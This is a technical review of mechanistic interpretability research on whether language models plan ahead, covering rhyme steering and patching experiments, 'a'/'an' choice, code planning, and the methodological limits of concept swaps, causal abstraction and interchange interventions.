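Given the test line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

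Steering at the last word worked in all 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models tested. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B. These are best-case results, taken from the layer where steering worked best in each model.

Ma and Rui compared the same two positions using activation patching. They took five pairs of first lines, with endings such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from the run on one line into the run on the other. The table shows how often the generated second line used the copied rhyme when they patched every layer at once.

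| Models | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | 1% to 76%, rising with size | 1% to 7% |
| Gemma 3, 1B to 12B | 37% to 90% | 0% to 1% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 70B | 59% to 87% | 0% to 2% |

The two studies agree on the models they share. Maar and colleagues found a second exception that Ma and Rui didn't, but the results are compatible because Ma and Rui didn't test any Gemma 2 models. Size alone can't explain the pattern, because Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are larger than both exceptions. The smallest Qwen models probably have low last-word rates because they rarely rhyme.

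Five pairs of lines is a small sample, and the 63% result from patching only layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B has a confidence interval from 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors built from 1,000 prompts. Steering at the line break then succeeded 85% to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, but it still did almost nothing in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

### How the rhyme travels in the two Gemma models

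In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word works in the early layers but stops working around layer 30, where patching the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. Presumably the model has copied the rhyme to the line break by then, so changing the last word in later layers doesn't affect the copy.

They traced the copying to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they replaced these heads' outputs at the line break with what the heads would have read from the other rhyme word, 57% of completions took the new rhyme. This is about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Doing the same with sets of randomly chosen heads had no effect.

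Maar and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B to study the next stage, in which words in the second line retrieve the rhyme. They steered the model at the line break and looked for points in the second line where the steered and unsteered models preferred different continuations. After a first line ending in "brick" and a second line beginning "And stood for years, enduring", the model normally prefers "every trick". When steered toward "-ain", it prefers "sun and rain".

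Two heads, in layers 30 and 31, carry most of this change. The researchers ran the model without steering but gave these two heads the outputs they would have had under steering. They then computed

share recovered = (*d*(patched) − *d*(unsteered)) / (*d*(steered) − *d*(unsteered)),

where *d* is the score of the first token of the new continuation minus that of the old one. For the "brick" couplet this is (4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6), or 89%. Over four couplets the share ranged from 59% to 93%. The researchers picked points where steering had a large effect, so four examples can't show how often these heads matter. They do show the rhyme influencing words that come before it.

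Both heads attend to the last word of the first line as well as to the line break. An experiment on Gemma-3-27B suggests that these two positions hold partly redundant information. The model still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either position alone, but not when they blocked both.

Ma and Rui leave open whether the representation at the line break matters in normal use or only when a researcher inserts one. This result helps answer that question because blocking attention does not insert a representation. If the model can rhyme without attending to the last word, its own representation at the line break is probably enough to supply the rhyme.

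### A replication at a different position

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026) reports replicating Haiku's planning site in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last word. In one, the third line ended in "about", so the natural rhyme was "-out". Jacopin suppressed the features for that rhyme and injected one for "around" at each token position in turn. The probability of "around" rose from about 5 in 100 million to 46% at one position and stayed flat at all the others.

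The graph looks like the one for Haiku, but its peak was at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, whereas Haiku's was at the line break, several words earlier. In July, Jacopin corrected the claim and added that the line break has no causal effect in either model. The correction largely reverses what the result means for planning, because a change made just before a word appears would also work on a model that improvises.

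*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), a September follow-up, covered four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Randomly chosen features also had their largest effects at the last token, so a peak there mostly reflects how close that position is to the output. Jacopin then injected a word at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In 703 of 720 samples, the injected word was the first word of the line and the rhyme didn't change.

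Jacopin chose these features because they promote particular output words, but a plan might use other features. So in a final test, Jacopin copied the entire activation at the line break, at every layer, from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was copied. This result doesn't depend on finding the right features, and it agrees with Ma and Rui's results for small models. It also fits Nainani and colleagues' conclusion that Gemma-2-2B improvised its rhyme for the carrot line. Jacopin describes the finding as a boundary condition on the Haiku result rather than a refutation, which seems right given the difference in scale.

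The April paper seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues in another way. Jacopin reports that six methods that don't use transcoder features, including steering with average differences, all failed to redirect a rhyme. However, Jacopin applied them at the last token of the prompt and counted a success only when a target word became the most likely prediction, whereas Maar and colleagues steered at the end of the first line and accepted any word in the new rhyme family.

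The choice of vector also matters. Jacopin's sweep included the word "about", but changing the features there had no effect, even though average-difference steering at the equivalent position worked in all 23 models in the other study. A feature that makes a model say "around" is probably a poor substitute for a representation of the sound to be rhymed.

### A plan or a cue?

The main dispute is about steering at the last word of the first line. A model that improvises can still attend back to that word when it reaches the end of the second line and choose a rhyme for it. Changing the word's representation would then change the rhyme even if the model had planned nothing. Maar and colleagues nevertheless take successful steering at that word as evidence that the model represents its planned rhyme there.

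Some of Ma and Rui's examples show why this inference is weak. In one, the first line ended with a woman walking home "into the dark". At the first layer, they replaced the activation for "dark" with the one for "night", and the model ended its second line with "a strange and eerie light". An activation at that depth encodes little more than the word itself, so the patch was much like changing "dark" to "night" in the poem, and any model that can rhyme would then have rhymed with "night".

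Hanna and Ameisen found a mechanism in the larger Qwen-3 models that resembles improvisation. The model shows little sign of a plan when it starts the second line. Towards the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending become active. They cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve features for its sound, such as "rhymes with -ayed", which then promote a word like "laid".

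Interventions support this account. The researchers took couplets that each model had originally rhymed and suppressed the features for an approaching line ending. In all but the smallest model, fewer than 20% of the couplets still rhymed. When the researchers strengthened these features near the start of the line, the rhyme came more than two words early. Sometimes the model rhymed several times, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

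The researchers also changed the rhyme itself. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and added those for another couplet's sound at 7 times their usual strength. In the 8B and 14B models, about 40% of couplets switched to the new rhyme. This is fairly good, since the 14B model produces a perfect rhyme only about 60% of the time without any intervention.

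Hanna and Ameisen call this forward planning, which fits their definition because an early representation causes a later rhyme. But the features represent a sound, and the model may not settle on "laid" until it reaches that point in the line. The experiment shows that the model depends on early information about the rhyme, but not that it chose a word early, and that early choice is what makes the Haiku result interesting.

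The line-break results in the two Gemma models are better evidence. A line break has no sound of its own, so the model must have moved information about the rhyme there before starting the second line. That information may include only the sound rather than a specific word. To test for a planned word, Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "light" and "night" after a first line ending in "tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so a vector that carried only the sound should have no effect.

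Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. These numbers are rough because the steering vectors came from a handful of prompts and the test used a single first line. They suggest that the larger model has at least a partial preference for a particular word at the line break. The researchers suspect that planning for specific words emerges as models get larger and would be easier to change in a model like Haiku.

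### Information that a model stores but doesn't seem to use

In most of the models where patching the line break fails, the only evidence for a plan at that position is that probes can decode the coming rhyme from it. Ma and Rui's probes predicted the rhyme better from the line break than from the first word of the second line. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew steadily with size, from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. But the causal effect of patching was absent in the 12B model and large in the 27B model.

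A likely reason is that the line break attends to the word before it and copies information about its sound, whether or not any later position uses that information. Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to "-ight" words and also to the line break after a first line that ends in one. It stays inactive at the line break after the second line, when no further rhyme is needed. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the words but not to the line break, and steering at the line break doesn't work in that model.

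Hanna and Ameisen found the same problem outside poetry. They gave models the opening of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama 3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal quite well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7.

They then copied the whole activation at that token, at every layer, from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other animal appeared less than 10% of the time in every model they tested. The model may have stored its choice across several positions, or it may not have selected an animal yet. In a phrase like "a small, curious fox", the words before "fox" would suit many animals, so selecting one early would do little to help the model produce those words.

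### Does the line lead up to its rhyme?

To test whether the words before a rhyme make it a more natural ending, Maar and colleagues used regeneration:

1. They let a model write the second line of a couplet.
2. They removed the first line, so that nothing told the model what to rhyme with.
3. They removed the last word of the second line and asked the same model to supply one.
4. They counted how often the new word belonged to the original rhyme family, and compared this with how often the other families came up by chance.

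For example, a model might be given only "And stood for years, enduring every". If it often completes it with an "-ick" word, the line itself must favour that rhyme. The original rhyme family came up more often than chance in every model. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme nearly as often as normal lines led to their own rhymes.

This is good evidence that second lines carry some information about their endings. It is less clear how far ahead the model planned. The test removes only one word, so a model could pass by adjusting just the two or three words before it. The poem's subject might also help, since first lines that end in "-ight" words may often be about light or the night, and a second line on the same subject could lead to "night" without any planning. This objection is weaker for steered lines because their first lines came from a different rhyme family, although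 the steering vector may carry some of the subject as well as the sound.

Hanna and Ameisen instead compared a line a model had written normally with one it had written while they steered it toward a new rhyme. They removed the last word from each and let the model finish both, with the poem's first line still present and the steering still on. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after both lines, whereas it should have done so more often after the steered line if that line led up to the new rhyme.

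The researchers also turned the steering off and had the model finish the steered line. It returned to the original rhyme about 60% of the time, so the new words did little to rule that rhyme out. It used the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time when finishing original lines, but this comparison is unfair because the researchers had selected couplets that rhymed.

In the 8B and 14B models, steering made lines diverge from the originals earlier than random sampling would have, but the changes didn't favour the new rhyme. A change in the intermediate words is therefore weak evidence of backward planning by itself, although it is all that Nainani and colleagues' definition requires of these words.

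Both groups tested Qwen models, so the choice of models can't fully explain why they disagree. The tests also differ in sensitivity. In the regeneration test, only the line points to a rhyme, and the test detects even a slight lean toward one. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line and the steering both push strongly toward particular rhymes, which could hide a small contribution from the words in between. Their rule for finding rhyme features also missed a fair number of them, so they may have changed only part of the representation.

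These models probably prepare for a rhyme a little, mostly near the end of the line, but rely much more on looking back at the first line. Hanna and Ameisen found some direct signs of this short-range preparation. In a few couplets, features for a specific word, such as "night", were active before the model wrote "in the night". When they strengthened these features in the middle of ordinary children's stories, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night".

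But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense, and had new wording that prepared for it. This short-range planning is much more limited than the rewriting seen in Haiku and closer to the one-word change that came with the "fight" to "light" swap in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

The clearest evidence for backward planning in open models comes from a much simpler task, choosing "a" or "an" before a noun such as "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested this with several hundred descriptions of jobs and objects. The smallest Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a", the more common article. The 14B model chose "an" more than 80% of the time when the noun needed it.

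In the 14B model's circuit for "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" are active at the last word and activate features that promote "an". When the researchers set the planning features to zero, the model became less likely to choose the correct "an". When they multiplied those features by five on prompts that a model had got wrong, the correct "an" became much more likely. This also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often fail because too few of the planning features are active.

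Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". Apparently the models use "a" by default and need the planned noun only to override it.

The planned noun seems to affect the article mainly through the features that promote "a" or "an", as a latent step requires. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening the "accountant" features while freezing all other features at their original values, which left only the direct effect on the output. The benefit mostly disappeared, and the change did harm as often as it helped. This is evidence against an explanation by parallel association, in which the "accountant" features may add directly to the score of "an" while other features promote both articles, with no intermediate step from noun to article.

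The model may instead treat "an accountant" as one long word. This is harder to believe for a second task, in which the model completes "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". Models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose the right verb. Smaller ones wrote things like "there are 1 dog", so they could work out the number but didn't use it in time to choose the verb.

The same approach worked less well in other languages. Qwen-3 had few planning features for choosing between "el" and "la" in Spanish, and changing them had little effect. In Chinese, a noun determines the measure word that comes before it. Replacing the features for one planned noun with those for another produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases. The direct effect alone was about half as large, so parallel association may explain a good part of this result.

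Maar and colleagues studied the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 of their models. They wrote questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart" and, at the end of the question, steered the model from one noun toward the other. This shifted the choice of article in the expected direction in every model. Steering can make "an" more frequent even in a model that seldom chooses it correctly unaided, so the result is consistent with the failures of small Qwen models.

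The steering vectors may also have encoded the choice of article, because they came from comparing questions whose answers begin with "an" with questions whose answers begin with "a". The researchers didn't run a direct-effects control. On strongly suggestive questions, steering produced the new noun much less often than a question about that noun would have. The breadth of this result is impressive, but Hanna and Ameisen's narrower experiment is better evidence that the model plans the noun before the article.

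Maar and colleagues tested the order more directly in a small experiment on Gemma-3-27B. They asked how many keys remain, began the answer with "Now there", and steered the model from an answer of 3 toward an answer of 1. This usually failed, but for one question the model wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they typed "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1". So the new verb can't have caused the new number, and the steering must have changed something about the number itself. Steering from 1 toward 3 changed the verb about half the time but never the number, so it may have affected only the grammar.

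These experiments show planning over a very short distance. The noun or number comes right after the word it influences, and the model only has to choose between two forms. To write a whole line that ends in "rabbit", the model has to choose a series of words that lead to it, and a model that can do one of these tasks may well be unable to do the other.

### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues tested whether the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B plans ahead when it writes code. They took 60 short Python problems that the model solved correctly, searched for features that promoted a later token, and suppressed those features to see whether the result met their strict definition of planning. They excluded cases in which the later token already appeared in the prompt or the model wrote nonsense after the suppression. This left 24 problems with a clear label, 13 for planning and 11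 for improvisation.

In one problem, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second elements. Python counts from zero, so the second element has index 1. Features that promote "1" were already active just before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket without giving a rule, and "1" never appeared. The comma makes sense only if something follows it, so this looks like backward planning over several tokens.

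Some of the other cases are less convincing. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, the model wrote a correct formula containing "*n* + 2". The earliest feature for the "2" was in the first layer, on the word "find" in the problem description. The model probably hadn't worked out the formula by that point, so the feature may have been a general cue that the model needed later. The researchers also mention features that passed their tests but mostly promoted tokens unrelated to the problem.

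The version of the model without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. These samples are small, and the planning problems may have been harder. On the tetrahedral problem, this version had features for the correct "2" but also features for a minus sign, which led it to write a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. This result is more informative than most suppression results because merely damaging the model would be unlikely to fix its answer.

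## What a successful swap proves

Suppressing the concept of Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku supports a different conclusion than replacing it with California. How much either experiment proves also depends on how the researchers found the directions they changed, and on whether the change left the model in a state it could plausibly reach by itself.

### Removing a concept and replacing it

Suppressing a concept tests whether it is necessary, meaning that the model can't give its answer without it. Inserting a concept tests whether it is sufficient to produce the matching answer in a prompt that would normally lead to a different one. If a model has two ways of getting from "Dallas" to "Austin", only one of which uses Texas, and either is enough alone, suppressing Texas won't change the answer even though the model uses it every time. The request for a capital is probably necessary but not sufficient,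 since inserting it into a sentence about the weather would not produce "Austin".

A swap removes one concept and inserts another, and the insertion is usually more informative. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that removal experiments test whether a model uses a concept but don't describe how the model uses it.

Even a successful insertion doesn't show that the whole effect goes through the concept. Let *Y* be the score of "Sacramento" minus the score of "Austin", and write *Y*(Dallas, California) for its value when the prompt names Dallas but the model's representation of the state is California. Geiger and colleagues' definitions then give three effects of changing the city from Dallas to Oakland:

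- total effect = *Y*(Oakland, California) − *Y*(Dallas, Texas)
- effect mediated by the state = *Y*(Oakland, California) − *Y*(Oakland, Texas)
- direct effect = *Y*(Oakland, California) − *Y*(Dallas, California).

Suppose *Y* is −5 for the normal Dallas prompt and +5 for the normal Oakland prompt, with the state accounting for 6 points of the difference and the city name for the other 4. Swapping California into the Dallas prompt gives −5 + 6 = 1, so the model answers "Sacramento", even though 40% of the effect bypasses the state. If the state accounted for only 4 points, the swap would give −1 and the model would still answer "Austin". In this example, a successful swap shows that the state carries more than half of the effect.

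The mediated effect includes every way the state representation influences the output. The representation of California might help the model look up a capital, or it might simply add to the score of "Sacramento", as in the points example at the start. Even if the representation mediated the entire effect, we couldn't tell from that which one was happening. Hanna and Ameisen's experiment on "a" and "an" went further by freezing the features between the planned noun and the output.

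### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction makes the logic of a swap more precise. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm with named steps and says which of the network's activations correspond to each step. For the Dallas question, the algorithm finds the city's state and then the state's capital. The researcher tests it with interchange interventions:

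1. Run the network on a "source" prompt, such as the one about Oakland, and record the activations for the chosen step.
2. Run it on a "base" prompt, such as the one about Dallas, with those activations in place of its own.
3. Make the same exchange in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the outputs agree. If the source and base prompts are identical, it equals the model's ordinary accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues used general concept vectors for their swaps in Claude Sonnet 4.5, rather than activations from a source prompt, but they scored the swaps in much the same way. Their 70% success rate on two-hop questions is therefore close to being an interchange intervention accuracy for the two-step algorithm.

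An accuracy of 70% doesn't mean that the model takes the latent step 70% of the time. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, say that at 100% the algorithm faithfully explains the network's behaviour under the interventions tested, and that higher accuracy justifies more confidence in the algorithm. Researchers rarely reach 100%, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that they usually estimate the figure from randomly sampled inputs. The measure also assumes that different steps of the algorithm correspond to separate activations, but a model may not represent a country and its capital separately.

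A more serious limitation is that rival algorithms can make the same predictions, as the additive model does for the Dallas swap. To tell the algorithms apart, researchers need cases where the predictions differ.

In a task that Geiger and colleagues use as an example, the same intervention should change the answer in opposite directions depending on the rest of the input. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. If the first pair is two triangles and the second is a triangle and a square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". An intervention that makes the network treat the first pair as a mismatch should change the answer to "true". If the second pair were two squares, the same intervention should change the answer from "true" to "false".

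Adding up separate cues can't give the right answer in both cases, because "first pair mismatched" would have to favour "true" in one and "false" in the other. Questions about capitals are a weaker test because California can favour "Sacramento" every time. Haiku's "opposite" and "synonym" features are more useful because the word they favour depends on the word they apply to.

### Why the new answer should be specific

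Almost any damage to a model can cause a wrong answer, but few kinds would cause the particular answer a researcher predicted. There are 49 state capitals other than Austin, so choosing one at random would produce "Sacramento" only about 2% of the time.

Damaging a model's computation can also favor particular answers, including the one a swap is meant to produce. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku without inserting anything, "Sacramento" had a probability of 33%. The California swap raised this to 97%, a large effect, but "Atlanta" and "Victoria" are probably better evidence because neither was an obvious default. The best comparison for any swap is how often the predicted answer appears when researchers remove the original concept or insert an unrelated one.

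Choosing replacements at random, as in the 50 two-hop questions, also strengthens the evidence. A method that only pushes the model toward famous capitals would do well on a few hand-picked examples but badly when the replacement could be any place in the category.

### A pathway the model doesn't normally use

A swap can produce the predicted answer by a route that the model never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two numbers, *h* = (*a*, *b*), and only *b* affects the rest of the network. On normal prompts *b* is always 0, while *a* is 1 for one type of prompt and −1 for another. So *a* carries information about the prompt type that has no effect on the output, and *b* stays constant even though changing it could alter the output.

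Now patch along the direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2, from an activation of (1, 0) into one of (−1, 0):

1. The source contains 1/√2 of *v* and the target contains −1/√2, so the difference is √2.
2. Adding √2 × *v* = (1, 1) to the target gives (0, 1).
3. The network reads *b* = 1 instead of *b* = 0, so its output changes.

All of the information in *v* came from *a*, which the network never uses, so the change in output doesn't show that the network uses that information. Patching along *a* alone would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged, and patching along *b* alone would do nothing because both activations have *b* = 0. The output changes only when the patched direction mixes *a* and *b*.

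Makelov and colleagues' toy network turns an input *x* into (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so its output equals *x*. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for the source input, although the third number, which normally determines the output, is still 1.

Makelov and colleagues also found a likely case in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and stops just before naming the person John gave something to. The model should answer "Mary", and it relies partly on a signal about which name is repeated. They searched for this signal in a feed-forward layer that earlier researchers had found to contribute little to the task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that, when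 patched, produces the desired output.

Patching the resulting direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47% on average, whereas patching the entire layer slightly increased it. Patching only the part of the direction that passes through the layer's output matrix reduced the preference by just 13.5%. Such directions are probably easy to find, because the matrix maps at least three quarters of the layer's dimensions to zero.

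The results were much better in the residual stream. Patching a direction found there by the same method made the model choose the wrong name, as intended, 75% of the time. This fell only to 63% when Makelov and colleagues kept just the readable part. They therefore consider residual-stream patches less prone to the illusion.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu and colleagues object to the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations often vary in dimensions that the next matrix ignores, so a faithful direction may well include some of those dimensions. If so, failing the test that keeps only the part that the matrix reads is no reason to reject a direction.

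Their example is the toy network's direction (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees is faithful. They keep only the part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The output is 1.8 instead of 5, so a good direction seems to fail the test, but only because they didn't rescale the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length one, and after rescaling to that length, the output is 5.

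That doesn't fix the test in this network, because the misleading direction passes it too. The network has only one output, so the readable parts of both directions point the same way. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction between faithful and misleading directions is artificial in the toy network, since rotating its middle layer turns each into the other.

Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the experiments are stronger. The feed-forward direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the gap between the two names' scores because several components often contribute to one answer, and three patches that each closed half the gap would together reverse it. Both positions are reasonable, since a change in the gap can reveal a small contribution, and we can claim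 that a swap controls the answer only if the answer changes.

Makelov and colleagues also looked for the illusion in factual recall, training a direction on a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that a direction trained this way may do nothing more than return the source's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

The J-lens swaps in Claude largely avoid these problems. They act on the residual stream, and nobody trained the vectors to produce the answers to the test questions. The illusion is also less likely because a J-lens vector reflects average effects on the output, so it gives no weight to anything the rest of the network never uses. In the two-number example, the vector would be (0, 1), and swapping along it would have no effect. A vector could still include something that the model uses in ordinary text but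 not in a particular question.

### Activations outside their normal range

Strong interventions also risk producing activations unlike those the model normally has. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common methods do this, including DAS and adding the average difference between two groups. The paper cites Lindsey and colleagues' multiplication of features by up to 15 as a possible example.

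Some of these departures are harmless, for example when later layers ignore the unusual part. Others wake up a unit that is normally silent. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, activations have four numbers, and a network assigns them to class A if any of three units is active. It always gets the two natural examples of each class right:

| | Activation |
|---|---|
| Class A | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) |
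| Class B | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Average of A minus average of B | (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) |
| First class B example plus this difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) |

One unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and is active if the result is positive. It is inactive for all four natural activations. For the patched activation, its value is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, while the two units that normally detect class A are inactive. So the network gives the intended answer, but through a mechanism it never uses for natural examples of class A.

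The cause is the fourth number, which is negative here but never below 0 in the natural examples. Setting it to 0 would turn off the extra unit and restore the original answer. Concept swaps can also create negative amounts when researchers suppress features strongly or double the exchange of J-lens coordinates, which is another reason to prefer swaps at normal strength.

Swaps can't completely avoid unusual activations. Exchanging Texas for California creates a combination of Dallas and California that ordinary text would rarely produce, though the amount of each may be normal. This is a serious problem if researchers claim that the model normally uses the concept, but it may be acceptable if they claim only that a direction is sufficient to control an answer.

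In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often interventions succeed through pathways the model doesn't normally use. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so they didn't affect normal behaviour. Switching them off showed whether an intervention had relied on them. The tasks were choosing a singular or plural verb and choosing "he" or "she".

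On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far an intervention moved an activation from its normal range did worse than chance at identifying misleading interventions. Holding later units within their usual ranges and checking whether the answer stayed the same worked better, but this check often failed when the planted pathway used an unusual combination of individually normal values.

Searching for a direction by its effect on the answer greatly increased the risk. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mostly on those pathways. On GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut this share to under 5%.

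The results are more encouraging for models without planted pathways. With standard methods, including average differences at up to five times their natural strength, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on units outside their normal range. The exception was a version of DAS constrained to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real information. About 30% of its successes on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious.

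This is encouraging for swaps that use simple, independently chosen directions, but not conclusive, because the same check detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases that involved unusual combinations of normal values. Liu and Chen's tasks also have only two possible answers and don't involve a bridge entity.

### Methods flexible enough to fit any algorithm

The swaps described so far add or exchange directions, which is a linear operation. Causal abstraction also allows nonlinear swaps, in which a researcher transforms the activations with another neural network, exchanges part of the result, and transforms it back.

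Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on this transformation, essentially any algorithm can be made to fit any network. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- Some activation at each layer can produce any given output.
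- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. If every prompt leaves a unique trace, a sufficiently flexible transformation can in effect recognise the prompt and choose an activation that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The fit is then perfect but gives no evidence about how the network computes its answer.

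Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They trained non-linear transformations on Pythia models doing a name task like the one above, and reached 100% interchange accuracy even on models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so the transformation must have supplied the algorithm.

Allowing only linear transformations largely prevents the transformation itself from learning the task. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear interchange accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. But it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a trained linear transformation may learn part of the task.

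Testing on new examples is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear transformation on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed to generalise. The theorem guarantees that a suitable transformation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples.

A linear method could miss something important if networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they do. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a small recurrent network as one example, but says that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model in which a non-linear representation plays the causal role of a variable. If that is right, a method restricted to linear representations may miss little in practice.

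The objection applies only weakly to the best concept swaps. A J-lens swap uses two fixed vectors, and the vector for "China" is the same whether the question asks for a capital or a continent, so it can't be tailored to each prompt. Researchers have more freedom when they choose many directions for each pair of countries, as Huang and Wang did with flags. Their method is still linear, but the extra freedom makes it more important to test the swap on new questions.

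### What a failed swap leaves open

A failed swap may mean that the model takes no latent step, that the researchers changed only part of the concept's representation, or that another route through the model produced the original answer. So the 30% of two-hop swaps that failed in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are not an estimate of how often the model skips the intermediate concept.

An intervention can easily be too narrow. Wu and colleagues trained directions to change the name-position signal in one attention layer of GPT-2. Intervening on the layer's whole output gave an interchange accuracy of about 48%. Intervening on any single attention head gave 0%, and intervening on the two most important heads together gave less than 20%. Someone who tested the heads only one at a time might have concluded that the layer didn't carry the signal.

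A linear swap could also fail because the representation is non-linear. When Sutter and colleagues tested a small network on comparing pairs, interchange accuracy in the third layer fell substantially with a linear transformation but stayed nearly perfect with a non-linear one. The network may still have held the intermediate results in a form that linear methods couldn't reach, or the non-linear transformation may have reconstructed them itself. These results alone don't show which explanation is correct.

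A larger replacement can help identify a poorly estimated direction. Ideally it comes from a prompt that asks a different question about the new concept, so that it is less likely to contain the new answer. If it works where a two-vector swap failed, the vectors were probably inadequate. Trying the original vectors on other questions also helps. If swapping France for China changes the model's answers about language and continent but not the capital, the vectors probably represent the countries well enough, and the model may use a separate mechanism for the capital question.

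Backup routes are harder to rule out. Makelov and colleagues mention that a model may store a concept in more than one place, or have components that activate only when something disrupts the usual ones. The looped model Ouro apparently recomputed the original concept after a swap, and the swap worked better when it was held in place for longer.

The scores of the competing answers may reveal a partial effect. In the earlier example where the state accounts for 4 of the 10 points, swapping in California leaves "Austin" in first place but reduces its lead from 5 points to 1. If the model did not use the state, the lead should change no more than it does when researchers insert an unrelated concept of similar strength.

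A failed swap is most convincing when the intervention was too broad to have missed the concept. Jacopin copied the whole activation at the line break, and the rhyme almost never changed. The copy included everything the model had stored at that position, so a badly estimated direction can't explain the failure. The result shows that what the models store at the line break is rarely enough to change the rhyme. It doesn't show that they make no use of it, because they could still attend to the last word of the first line.

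## Tests that exclude shortcuts: filtered questions and invented facts

Besides changing a model's activations, researchers can choose questions on which the shortcuts shouldn't work, so that a correct answer is evidence of a latent step. Some have filtered questions about the real world to remove the obvious shortcuts. This tests ordinary models on what they already know, but it can't guarantee that no shortcut is left. Others have taught models invented facts, which gives researchers much more control, but the model is often a small network that has learned little else.

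### Removing the questions a model could guess

Yang, Kassner and colleagues designed their 2024 dataset to exclude the subject–object and relation–object shortcuts they had described. They removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. They also removed questions that a model could answer by guessing or by using only part of the question. They then measured

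latent composability = questions answered correctly without written steps ÷ questions for which the model knows both facts.

Counting only questions for which the model knows both facts separates a failure to combine them from simple ignorance.

The best models reached 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year, as in the question about Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics. Models did much better when they could write out the steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues also found the bridge entity in the activations more often for the types of question that models answered well, which is what we would expect if the models were using it.

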